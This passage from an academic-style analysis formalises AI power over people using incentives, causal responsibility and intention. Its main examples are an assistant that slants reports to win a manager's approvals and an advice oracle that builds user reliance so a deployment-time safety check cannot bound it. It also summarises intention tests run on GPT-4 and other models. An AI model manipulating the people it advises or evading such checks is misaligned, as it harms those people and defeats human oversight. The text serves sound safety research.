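As reliance grows, there is less to gain from increasing it, so the best policy is to build reliance early and then stop. With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold for γ is 0.5. An oracle with γ = 0.45 never builds reliance. One with γ = 0.55 does so twice, which brings ε to 0.19, and one with γ = 0.9 continues until ε is at least 8/9. The same reward can therefore be harmless in short sessions and lead to near-total reliance in long relationships. In another of Oberman's examples, with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the first message that encourages reliance takes fifteen later rounds to make up for the reward it loses, so the optimal oracle never sends one in a fifteen-round session but does in a sixteen-round one.

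Oberman uses this to show that a safety check at deployment can fail. Suppose the check certifies a low initial ε and requires every message to shift behaviour by no more than the current ε. Every message passes, because a message can only have an effect when the person follows it. But the oracle can still raise ε. Unless the check accounts for how patient the oracle is, it cannot guarantee any limit on the eventual loss short of 100 per cent.

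Two other safeguards work better but are only partial. Enforcing a fixed limit on ε throughout the relationship caps how much of the guarantee the person can lose, though it may leave the oracle with a reason to build reliance up to that limit. Resetting reliance to zero often enough removes the reason to build it. Neither safeguard reverses changes the oracle has already made to the person's situation.

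The model also covers power that is never exercised. Suppose action A is worth 1 to the person, B is worth 0, and the person would choose A on their own. A benevolent oracle always recommends A, so the person gets 1 every round. But if ε is 0.8, they can guarantee only 0.2, because the oracle could start recommending B. Oberman's measure counts that possibility as lost control, even if the oracle never recommends B. He bases this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a person is unfree when someone else has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not the other person uses it.

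It is less clear that the oracle itself has all of this power. The definition considers every message the channel allows, including ones this oracle might never send. Including them is a sensible precaution when nobody knows what the oracle will do, but the definition may then describe the person's exposure better than the oracle's ability. On Goldman's test, we would also have to show that the oracle would recommend B if it had a reason to want B.

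The larger gap is in how the model represents advice. A person in it either follows the message or carries on as before. They never use it to form a new plan, such as inferring from a detour that there is traffic ahead and choosing a third route. Oberman shows that people who can do this keep at least as strong a guarantee as those in the model, but he leaves open whether their guarantee always falls as reliance rises. This matters for the assistant and the manager because a slanted report probably works mostly by changing what the manager believes about the proposal. The model also leaves out power that works by changing what a person wants, which Lukes thought was the hardest kind to see.

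## Intention as the link between incentive and responsibility

When a slanted report has led to an approval, we may want to know whether the assistant intended to get that approval by slanting it. Intention belongs to a particular act, as responsibility does, but it also depends on what the agent stood to gain, as an incentive does. If the causal models used for incentives and responsibility can also define intention, it may help settle whether the two are distinct or aspects of the same thing.

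### Would the agent have done it anyway?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the test that an agent intends an outcome when it would have acted differently if the act had not affected that outcome. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to a side track, where it kills one. They would have diverted it even if the person on the side track had been sure to survive, so they did not intend the death.

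The simple test fails when an agent has several motives. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units to him. If either one were about to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death, which is plainly wrong.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables. An agent intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set that meets two conditions:

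1. With every variable in the set fixed at the value it takes under the agent's act, some alternative act has at least as high an expected utility.
2. No smaller part of the set meets the first condition.

Planting the bomb earns Louis 100 if he stays out of prison. With only Rufus's death fixed, staying at home earns him 50, which is not enough to change his mind. With both deaths fixed, staying at home earns him 100. The smallest set of outcomes that is enough to change his mind contains both deaths, so he intends both. If he gained 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, fixing Rufus's death would be enough, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

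The answer depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with a second job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to the modeller, but suggest using a default act or whatever act society regards as right. For the assistant, a neutral report is a natural choice of alternative on both grounds.

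What an agent intends also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. Whoever pulls the lever intends the death if a single variable covers both the hit and the death, but intends only the hit if the model has a separate variable for each. Similarly, a modeller could excuse an assistant by separating "the manager accepts the report's claims" from "the manager is wrong about the proposal", so that the assistant intends to persuade the manager but not to mislead them.

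So far, the definition only identifies which variables an agent intends to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about the best value of each such variable it considers possible.

### From intention to actual cause

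Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to this last step. They imagine a recommender that is rewarded when a user keeps watching. It can hold the user's attention with addictive content, but sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender even more reward and is therefore the best possible outcome. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to watch while asleep, which it cannot influence, but does not intend the watching it causes with addictive content.

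Their solution is to attach intention to particular settings of the background factors. Let π be the policy the agent chose, π̂ an alternative, Y a set of variables, and W the settings in which we fix those variables. The agent intends the outcomes of Y in the settings W if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W at its values under π],

and neither Y nor W could be smaller.

In the original advice case, a neutral report (0.4) does as well as a slanted one (1) only if we guarantee approval from every unwilling manager. Guaranteeing approval from willing managers adds nothing, so the minimality requirement removes those settings. The assistant therefore intends approval when the manager is unwilling but not when the manager is willing, even though it sends both the same report and can't tell them apart.

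A theorem then connects intention with responsibility. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in the same setting, fixing the outcome there would change nothing, and minimality would have removed that setting. So the alternative must produce a different outcome, and the decision passes the "but for" test.

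A corollary in the paper is that an agent never intends an outcome that would be the same under every policy, but there seems to be an exception when an agent intends several outcomes together. Suppose the manager is certainly unwilling, and so approves only after a slanted report. A colleague complains if the manager approves after a neutral report or rejects after a slanted one, so nobody complains after either report. The assistant earns 1 for an approval without a complaint. A neutral report would earn as much as a slanted one only if we fixed both the approval and the lack of a complaint, because fixing the approval alone would lead to a complaint. The assistant therefore intends the lack of a complaint, even though it could not have changed it. The theorem still holds, because whether anyone complains depends on the report when the approval is held fixed.

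This dependence can always be found without changing any other variable from its actual value, so an outcome the agent intends has degree of responsibility 1 in the agent's model. In the example with a willing manager, the slanted report had degree 1/2, and the assistant does not intend the approval.

The theorem holds in one direction only. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The fire causes both results, but he intends only the payout, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. A footnote in Carey's thesis calls intention and actual causation equivalent, which this example rules out. Lawyers sometimes use a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects the agent was almost certain would follow. An assistant that slants its reports only because slanted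 ones are livelier could have indirect intent to obtain approvals, but not direct intent under these definitions.

Intention also depends on the agent's own model, which may be wrong. If the assistant thinks the manager reads its reports but the manager ignores them, it can intend the manager's approval without causing it. In a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith without realising that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones intends the death but has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 if Black was certain to succeed. Both verdicts are reasonable, but the first uses Jones's beliefs, which leave out Black's plan, and the second uses probabilities that include it. If Jones cared only about Smith's death and had been sure of Black's plan, he would have gained nothing by using the poison, and their definition of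 intention would not count the death as intended.

### Adding an influence and taking it away

Carey makes the comparison with incentives easier by writing intention in two forms. Let π* be the policy the agent chose and π′ an alternative with lower expected utility. Write E* and E′ for expectations under the two policies, and Z* and Z′ for the values that a set of variables Z takes under each. There is additive intent to influence the variables in Z if Z is a smallest set for which

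E′[U(Z*)] ≥ E*[U],

and subtractive intent if Z is a smallest set for which

E*[U(Z′)] ≤ E′[U].

To test for additive intent, the notion used in the two earlier papers, we give the worse policy the better policy's influence on Z and check whether it then does as well as the better policy. To test for subtractive intent, which Carey added, we remove that influence from the better policy and check whether it then does no better than the worse one. Both conditions hold for the manager's decision in the original advice case. A neutral report with guaranteed approval earns 1, and a slanted report that leaves managers to their prior inclinations earns 0.4.

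The simple test does not distinguish between additive and subtractive intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention two reasons why the bomb might make no difference to Rufus: a heart attack and a bomb-proof vest. The heart attack guarantees the outcome Louis wants, as in additive intent, while the vest blocks his influence, as in subtractive intent. Louis would plant the bomb in either case, but other agents may act differently in the two cases.

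Subtractive intent is closer than the other kind of intent to the instrumental control incentive, because both start from the better policy and replace part of its influence. But an incentive requires only a change in expected utility, while subtractive intent requires it to drop to the alternative policy's level.

Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues proved this for their definition, and Carey extended the result to both kinds. Without such a path, fixing the variable leaves utility unchanged, so the better policy remains better than the worse one. With such a path, both kinds of intent arise in the model used earlier for the incentive, where each variable on the path copies the one before it.

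A designer who removes the path therefore removes the incentive, and also rules out intention if the agent's model lacks the path too. A recommender whose model wrongly links users' opinions to its reward could still intend to change those opinions, even if the designers had cut the real connection.

### Where intention and incentive disagree

An assistant's intentions can differ from its incentives, partly because intentions depend on the model it believes and incentives on the true model. For example, an assistant that learned its policy from managers who read reports may still intend to secure approval when advising a manager who doesn't, although there is no incentive to influence this manager. An incentive can also exist in the true model even if no assistant has yet discovered it.

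Intention also differs from a control incentive in that it depends on the policy the agent chose, while the incentive must be present under every optimal policy. The assistant in the earlier example could earn its full reward by filing the proposal under a category that needs no approval. If it slants the report instead, it intends the manager's approval when slanting is compared with sending a neutral report. But there is no control incentive on the manager's decision, because filing was also optimal. The intention disappears too if slanting is compared with filing, since filing would have earned just as much.

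They can disagree even when the agent's model is accurate and only one policy is optimal. Suppose a slanted report also produces engagement, S, so that S = D, and the developers give the full reward for either result, so U = 1 if H = 1 or S = 1. Slanting then receives a reward of 1. A neutral report produces no engagement and receives only the 0.4 from willing managers, so slanting is the only optimal policy.

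To test for a control incentive on the manager's decision, we keep the slanted report but give H the value it would have after a neutral one. Engagement is still 1, so utility stays at 1, and there is no control incentive on H. There is none on S either, because the manager still approves. But if we replace both values at once, expected utility falls to 0.4. Carey defines the incentive for both single variables and sets, so there is a control incentive on H and S together.

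If approval were certain, a neutral report would earn 1 and the assistant would have no reason to slant it. The assistant therefore has additive intent on the manager's decision alone, and also on engagement alone, whereas its subtractive intent covers the two as a pair.

The incentive on a single variable fails here in the same way as the "but for" test in the forest fire. Removing only one of the assistant's two routes to its reward does not reduce its reward. As in the forest fire, the remedy is to change something else as well. If we set engagement to 0, utility depends on approval again.

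The answers change again when the reward requires both results instead of either one. Each figure in the table is the expected utility after fixing the variables named in the second column. A slanted report normally earns 1 under both rules, while a neutral one earns 0.4 when either result is enough and 0 when both are required.

| Reward rule | What we fix | Neutral report, with values from the slanted one | Slanted report, with values from the neutral one |
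|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Approval | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | Engagement | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | Both | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both are needed | Approval | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both are needed | Engagement | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both are needed | Both | 1 | 0 |

When the reward requires both results, approval and engagement each have a control incentive, since replacing either value lowers utility. Under additive intent, the assistant intends them only as a pair. Under subtractive intent, it intends engagement but not approval, because willing managers keep utility at 0.4, above the 0 that a neutral report earns. So none of the three tests, applied to one variable at a time, reliably detects that the assistant is using the manager.

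Testing larger sets helps, but the definition of incentive needs a minimality requirement like the one for intention. Otherwise, an assistant with an incentive to influence the manager's decision also has an incentive to influence the set containing that decision and the report's font.

The diagram still gives the right warning in the engagement case. A path runs from the report through the manager's decision to utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on that decision, although the exact reward rule removes it. A developer who calculated the incentive precisely might worry less than one who had looked only at the arrows, but would be wrong to, because the assistant slants every report just as it did before. If the developers later stopped rewarding engagement, the control incentive on approval would return without any change in the assistant's behaviour.

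### Inferring intention from behaviour

These calculations assume that we know the agent's model and utility, but for trained systems we usually know neither. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test. We guarantee an outcome and watch whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have changed it, the agent intended the outcome.

They prove that this test agrees with their original definition under two assumptions. The agent must choose an optimal policy after every intervention, and depart from the alternative policy only when it gains something. The advice case shows why the second assumption matters. When the reward depends only on approval and slanting carries no penalty, an assistant with guaranteed approval is indifferent between the two reports. It might keep slanting, in which case the test would miss its intention. If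 slanting reduced its reward by 0.1, it would switch to a neutral report.

They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its intention, or at least not a sufficient reason for its policy. This conclusion is qualified because it wasn't feasible to test every possible set of outcomes. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course to collect them, so they did intend to get the coin.

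They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it aimed for "monkey" first and then changed its approach, which suggests that it also intended the intermediate step.

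These are individual conversations, and one of them shows a problem with the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text described until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Tests that change a language model's prompt generally face this difficulty, because the sentence that fixes the outcome may also change what the model takes the situation to be, or which goal it pursues.

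Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) later turned the test into multiple-choice benchmarks in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, using GPT-4 to write the questions. A user with a headache might ask what to do, and the options include taking a painkiller, resting in a quiet room and drinking alcohol. The researchers then add that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model scores a point for intending to help if it first picks a helpful option and then switches to a different helpful one.

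Within each model family, larger models scored higher. GPT-4, the larger Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score. Worked examples raised the large models' scores and lowered those of the small ones. Ward and colleagues link the small models' low scores to their weaker reasoning, so the benchmark probably measures comprehension as well as intention.

A separate benchmark covered unethical means to a goal. In one question, the user wants a better job, and the only suitable one is their superior's. The model can suggest discussing the user's ambitions or spreading rumours about the superior. The researchers then remove the condition that the superior's job is the only suitable one. A model that recommends rumours only when the condition holds counts as intending the unethical means. Random answers would score 0.25, and many models scored about that.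 GPT-3.5 scored highest and a Llama chat model with 13 billion parameters scored lowest.

That Llama model scored low despite usually choosing the unethical option. It did so in both versions of the question, so its answer rarely changed and the test did not count the choice as intentional. An assistant that slants every report out of habit would pass for the same reason. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current systems.

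The method could also distinguish the redundant routes in the engagement case. Suppose again that slanting reduces the assistant's utility by 0.1. If we guarantee approval, a neutral report yields 1 and a slanted one yields 0.9, so the assistant stops slanting. If we make the manager ignore reports, a slanted report still yields 0.9 through engagement and a neutral one yields 0.4, so the assistant continues to slant. If we only guaranteed approval, we would miss that engagement is a second sufficient reason to slant.

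Even a well-designed experiment does not settle what the agent believes. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies Antony Duff's legal definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns which actions earn rewards without learning a model of its surroundings. Its reward could perhaps stand in for wanting, but it is doubtful that the agent believes its act might bring about the result. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which proposes a quantitative measure of intention, notes that there is still no consensus on a formal definition and cites a textbook that warns against attempting one.

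*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) judges intent by an algorithm's design, which avoids the question of what the algorithm believes. An outcome counts as intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. This test would cover an assistant built to win approvals, whatever it believes, although the intention then seems to belong to its developers. The test would not apply if an assistant learned to slant reports without anyone having planned it.

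## Whether incentives and responsibility together amount to power

An agent intends to influence someone only if it has something to gain from doing so and acts to gain it. But a godfather whose men anticipate his wishes doesn't act at all, and an assistant may have considerable influence over a manager without gaining anything from it. If incentives and responsibility are to replace the older definitions of power, together they have to cover both cases.

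One could combine incentives and responsibility into a strict test, under which A has power over B only if A has an incentive to influence what B does and is also responsible for what B did. Under a looser test, either condition would be enough. The strict test misses every case of power that the loose test misses, so if either test captures every case, the loose one does.

### Five versions of the advice case

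In every version below, the assistant cannot see the manager's inclination, and 40 per cent of managers would approve anyway. The versions differ in what the developers reward, and one also differs in how often the manager reads the report.

The incentive gap is how much the assistant's expected utility would change if the manager decided as they would have after the other report. Responsibility is the degree to which the assistant is responsible for the manager's decision, including a rejection. Capacity is how much a slanted report would change the approval rate, whether or not the assistant sends one.

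| Version | Report sent | Incentive gap | Responsibility, unwilling manager | Responsibility, willing manager | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward for approval (U = H) | Slanted | 0.6 | 1 for approval | 1/2 for approval | 0.6 |
| 2. Reward for engagement (U = S, with S = D) | Slanted | 0 | 1 for approval | 1/2 for approval | 0.6 |
| 3. Reward for approval, manager reads half the reports | Slanted | 0.3 | 1 for approval if the manager reads it, otherwise 0 | 1/2 for approval if the manager reads it, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |
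| 4. Constant reward | Neutral | 0 | 1 for rejection | 0 for approval | 0.6 |
| 5. Reward for rejection (U = −H) | Neutral | 0.6 | 1 for rejection | 0 for approval | 0.6 |

The version with a reward for approval is the original advice case, where both families work as hoped. The gap of 0.6 explains why the assistant slants its advice. After a particular approval, the assistant's degree of responsibility is 1 if the slant was necessary for it and 1/2 if the slant was one of two sufficient causes.

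When the assistant is rewarded for engagement, it sends the same reports and managers make the same decisions. But its effect on those decisions is now a side effect, as it was when the developers rewarded a lively style. The assistant therefore has an impact incentive on the decisions, relative to a baseline of neutral reports, but no control incentive. Its responsibility stays the same because the reward isn't part of that calculation. If the strict test requires a control incentive, this assistant would have no power under it, although no manager could tell it apart from the assistant rewarded for approvals.

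If the manager reads only half the reports and otherwise follows their prior inclination, the gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, as it was when a colleague's note cancelled half the slants. The gap is the same for every manager because the assistant doesn't know in advance who will read the report, but responsibility differs between managers. An unwilling manager who doesn't read the report rejects the proposal, so there is no approval for the assistant to be responsible for.

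If a willing manager never reads the report, its degree of responsibility for the approval is zero under the 2005 definition of causation but 1/3 under the 2001 definition, which Chockler and Halpern used. The 2001 definition gives 1/3 because approval would depend on the slant after two changes, making the manager unwilling and having them read the report. This is the same mistake as blaming the man who loaded a gun that nobody fired. The 2005 definition avoids it by also considering the case where the manager is unwilling and the report is still unread, in which the slant does not produce an approval.

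An assistant with a constant reward has no incentives, since nothing can change its utility. Every policy is optimal for it, so we can suppose it happens to send neutral reports. If the manager is unwilling, the neutral report has degree of responsibility 1 for the rejection, through omission, because a slanted report would have led to approval. If the manager is willing, the neutral report is not a cause of the approval, so the assistant's degree of responsibility is 0.

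The assistant with a reward for rejection also reports neutrally, since neutral reports earn it −0.4 on average and slanted ones would earn −1. It influences managers only by not slanting its reports, yet it has a control incentive on their decisions, because replacing those decisions with the ones they would make after a slanted report lowers its utility by 0.6. It sends the same reports and has the same responsibility as the assistant with a constant reward, so one could not tell from a record of their actions which assistant had a reason for them.

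The formal definition requires only that utility change, while Carey more loosely describes the incentive as present when an agent can raise its expected utility by influencing a variable. Suppose the assistant gains 2 for engagement and loses 1 for each approval, so that U = 2S − H. Its expected utility is 1 if it slants the report and −0.4 if it reports neutrally, so it slants. If managers then decided as they would after a neutral report, its expected utility would rise to 1.6. Under the formal definition, the assistant therefore has an incentive to control a decision that it would prefer not to affect.

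### Power that neither family detects

The assistant with a constant reward has no incentive, and when the manager is willing it has no responsibility either. So it fails even the loose test, although its capacity is 0.6.

The assistant had no power over that decision, because a willing manager approves whatever the report contains, so the zero for responsibility is correct there. But when we say that someone has power over a person, we usually mean for longer than one decision. The manager would be unwilling to approve about sixty out of a hundred proposals, and the assistant could reverse the outcome of each of those. On the loose test, the assistant would gain and lose power over the manager from one proposal to the next, depending on what the manager already thought of each.

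Control incentives and responsibility measures together meet several of the requirements that older definitions of power suggested. They provide a counterfactual, they apply to a particular person's decision, and responsibility, at least, comes in degrees. They fail the requirement that a definition should also cover power that nobody uses.

### Recovering the capacity

A defender of combining incentives and responsibility can reply that these tests use the tools too narrowly. We considered only the goal the assistant has and the outcome that occurred, but we could have considered all the goals it might have had, or all the outcomes that might have occurred. Neither Everitt and colleagues nor Chockler and Halpern make the calculations that follow, which extend their definitions to the advice case. Everitt and colleagues also warn that their results do not help compare the strength of different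 incentives, so treating the gap as a quantity goes beyond what they claim.

Take incentives first, and let the assistant's utility depend only on the manager's decision. Let u1 be the value it places on approval and u0 the value it places on rejection, both between 0 and 1. A slanted report then has expected utility u1, and a neutral one has 0.4 × u1 + 0.6 × u0. The difference is

u1 − (0.4 × u1 + 0.6 × u0) = 0.6 × (u1 − u0).

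The size of the gap is greatest when one value is 1 and the other is 0, meaning the assistant cares only about getting an approval or only about getting a rejection. It is then 0.6, the same as Dahl's amount of power in this case. Keeping the values between 0 and 1 stops the scale of the reward from affecting the result.

In general, if the approval rate is p1 after a slanted report and p2 after a neutral one, the largest gap is |p1 − p2|. If the manager chooses among several suppliers instead of approving or rejecting one proposal, the largest gap between two reports is the total variation distance between the resulting distributions of choices, which Oberman used to measure an oracle's power. Because we ask what the assistant could get if it wanted it, this is close to Goldman's test, but we don't need to say how likely each goal is.

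This version of the gap is also easier to measure. Everitt and colleagues note that a control incentive corresponds to what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect on utility that passes through a given variable. Separating that part from the rest normally requires comparing what the same manager would do after each report. When utility depends only on the manager's decision, the whole effect passes through that decision, so a company could measure it by sending slanted reports to one random group of managers and neutral reports to another, then comparing approval rates.

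We get the same figure if we calculate the expected degree of responsibility for whatever the manager decides, including responsibility through omission. For a neutral report, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. For a slanted report, it is also 0.6 under the strict rule for blame, which counts only the managers whose decision the report determines.

Averaging like this has a precedent in the Shapley–Shubik index. As Riker states it, a voter's power is the number of orderings in which that voter is pivotal, divided by the total number of orderings. In the advice case, a slanted report and a willing manager are each enough for approval, so whichever comes first is pivotal. The assistant and the manager are each pivotal in one of the two orderings, so the index gives them 1/2 each. This differs from 0.6 because the index weights every ordering equally and doesn't use the probability that a manager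 is willing.

The two ways of recovering capacity can give different results. Suppose half of all managers approve only after a slanted report, while the other half distrust the assistant and approve only after a neutral one. The approval rate is 0.5 for either report, so the largest gap is 0, as is Dahl's measure. But every manager's decision depends on the report, so expected responsibility is 1. If the assistant can tell the two kinds of manager apart before it writes, the gap for each kind also becomes 1, because it can choose a report that produces either decision. The gap seems the better figure for judging what the assistant could achieve, but someone worried about how much depends on its reports might prefer expected responsibility.

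Expected responsibility is also harder to estimate. If an experiment found only that approval rates were 0.7 with slanting and 0.4 without it, the share of managers whose decision depends on the report could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The share is 0.3 if slanting puts no one off, and 0.9 if it wins over 60 per cent of managers and loses 30 per cent.

### What the recovery costs

Looking at all possible goals means ignoring the goal the assistant has. The main reason to study incentives was to distinguish the assistant that pushes for approvals from the one that holds back and the one that doesn't care. We can't do this with the largest gap, because it is 0.6 in every version where the manager reads all the reports.

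The calculation also assumes that the assistant could acquire a new goal without managers treating it differently. A manager may trust an adviser because the adviser has no stake in the decision. If managers would disregard the reports once they learned that the assistant was rewarded for approvals, as in the earlier example, its capacity is 0.6 only while they don't know about the reward. The figure is still useful, since developers can change a reward without telling the people who read the reports.

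Counting omissions creates a different problem, because bystanders become causes, like the hundred colleagues who could each have sent a note. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a simpler case, in which Bob does nothing and Tom stays alive. Bob could have shot Tom, so on their definition he has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for Tom's being alive. Since it is good that Tom is alive, they consider praise instead, but it would be odd to praise Bob for not shooting him. For praise, they therefore compare an act only with a default action, typically doing nothing, so Bob earns none.

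If we apply the same solution to the assistant, we no longer count the capacity we had just recovered. The natural default is a neutral report, which is what the assistant with a constant reward sends. It makes no difference compared with the default, so its expected responsibility returns to 0. Ranking possible worlds by how normal they are has the same effect if neutral reports are the norm. A default that keeps us from counting every bystander also makes us miss unused power.

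It isn't obvious that a measure of capacity should exclude the bystanders. Each colleague could have stopped the approval by sending a note, and a supplier who wanted the proposal rejected might do well to ask one of them. It seems wrong to call them responsible. But if we keep the number and stop calling it responsibility, it is just the effect of an intervention on the manager's decision, which we could already have calculated from the causal model. Carey makes a similar point about incentives in general. Given abundant experimental data, researchers might compute properties such as fairness directly, and would then not need incentive concepts.

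### Interests, resistance, cost and authority

Suppose we accept the 0.6. It still leaves out several things that people often have in mind when they speak of power over others.

The table does not show whether managers gain or lose. Suppose a third of the proposals that managers would have rejected are good for them, and the rest are bad. Slanted reports then leave managers better off in 20 per cent of all cases and worse off in 40 per cent. If all the proposals they would have rejected were good for them, managers would be better off in 60 per cent of cases and never worse off. The table's figures are the same in both scenarios, but Lukes would see an exercise of power only where the assistant acts against managers' interests.

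Other definitions of power refer to what B wants. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, use "power" for control over rewards or penalties that lets A get B to comply when B is otherwise unwilling. An assistant that can only write reports has no power in this sense, even if it changes many decisions.

A modeller could add the manager's interests to the causal influence diagram as a second utility node, but someone would still have to decide what those interests are. People may disagree about that even when they agree about approval rates. In *Power and luck*, Lukes and Haglund ask whether power can be a purely analytical concept, so that people who disagree about whether the powerful act legitimately could still agree on who has power. People could agree on the figure of 0.6 despite such disagreements, but only because it leaves out the manager's interests.

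The ability to resist is missing too. Suppose two managers both approve after every slanted report. One could check the report's sources in ten minutes but never does, while the other has no access to them. The assistant's capacity is the same with both, although the first manager could end it by checking. Dahl mentions in a footnote that John French defined A's power over B as the greatest force A can exert on B minus the greatest resisting force B can mobilise. On French's measure, the assistant has less power over the manager who could check the sources, even if that manager never does.

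Taken too far, this would make nearly all advisers powerless, since most people can ignore advice. But ignoring it usually has a cost. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, the economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued that a measure of power has to include both sides' opportunity costs as well as the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. He called B's cost of refusing the "strength" of A's power, and A's cost of acquiring or using that power its "cost".

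Dahl's professor, who gets a student to read a book by threatening to fail him, illustrates why the strength of power matters as well as its amount. Suppose a colleague has just as much effect by offering a small prize to a student who has nothing else to do. Dahl's measure gives both professors the same amount of power, 0.98, but the first has stronger power because his student would fail the course by refusing, while the other would only miss a small prize. If both students were offered a well-paid holiday job, the first would probably keep reading and the second would probably put the book aside.

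This is difficult to apply to the advice case. A manager who believes a slanted report has little reason to refuse, and the apparent cost of refusing is the loss of a proposal that the report itself made look good. In *Some questions about the concept of power*, Nagel (1968) argued that Dahl's conditions exclude influence through manipulated information and anticipated reactions, and proposed modifying Harsanyi's approach to allow for both. Some such change seems necessary for the approach to cover an assistant that can influence people only through what it writes.

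The cost to A is easier to add, and the incentive gap omits it. Suppose the developers reward approvals but deduct 0.7 for a slanted report. Slanting now earns 0.3 and a neutral report earns 0.4, so the assistant stops slanting. It could still raise the approval rate by 0.6, but it has no reason to. The incentive gap is 0.6 with or without the deduction, because we calculate it by changing the manager's decision and leaving the assistant's report as it was.

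Blameworthiness handles this better, though only for omissions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reduce an agent's blameworthiness if the alternative would have cost more. When the assistant gives a neutral report and rejections result, the alternative is a slanted report that costs 0.7. If we set N, their weight for excusing costs, to 1, the degree of blameworthiness falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. We could read this as capacity adjusted for the cost to A, if we are willing to choose a value for N. But when the assistant does slant the report, the alternative costs less, so the assistant's blameworthiness for approvals stays at 0.6 however much slanting cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want the degree of praiseworthiness to rise with the cost of the act. That makes sense for someone who risks their life to help, but an agent that can influence people only at a high cost to itself surely has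 less power.

Costs also show that power can run in both directions. If the manager decides whether the deduction of 0.7 applies, the manager controls which report the assistant sends, but the assistant's report could still change what the manager decides. For cases where both sides can exert pressure, Harsanyi used a somewhat different measure of strength, based on game theory. In *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (1962), he tried to extend the measures of both the amount and the strength of power to larger groups. Nagel pointed out that a weaker party can influence a stronger one, and thought Harsanyi's formulation of the costs of power had pitfalls. A single figure for the assistant's power over the manager doesn't show these costs or the manager's power over the assistant.

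Finally, an assistant has authority if company rules require managers to follow its recommendations. It then has a right to their compliance that a merely persuasive assistant lacks, even if both change the same number of decisions. A manager who follows a binding recommendation can point to the rule, while one who was persuaded has to defend the decision as their own. Dahl knew that he was leaving this difference out. He cites Max Weber's view that authority is a special case of power, but he uses "power", "influence", "control" and "authority" interchangeably where convenient, because he wanted the basic idea behind all of them. A causal model can include the rule as one more cause of what managers do, but it can't settle whether the company was entitled to make the rule or whether managers are right to follow it.

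### Which purposes the combination serves

Whether these gaps matter depends on why someone wants to know who has power, and Morriss's three purposes give different answers.

Incentives and capacity are both useful in practice, and should be kept separate. A company choosing between an assistant rewarded for approval and one with a constant reward should know that either could change 60 per cent of decisions, but only the first has a reason to. A supplier who wants a proposal approved would find the assistant with a constant reward easiest to recruit, because even a tiny reward for approvals would make slanting its only optimal policy. Its lack of any incentive is therefore reassuring only if nobody else can add one. Responsibility is less helpful here, because the assistant has nothing to be responsible for until it has acted.

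Incentives and responsibility together do better for moral purposes. To decide whom to blame for an approval, we want to know what the assistant did, whether it made a difference and whether it had a reason to do it. But Chockler and Halpern don't claim to define moral responsibility, since their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge whether he acted wrongly we would have to consider what else he could have done. Considering blameworthiness and intention fills some of this gap. Unused capacity matters less when assigning blame, except that an agent without it has an excuse.

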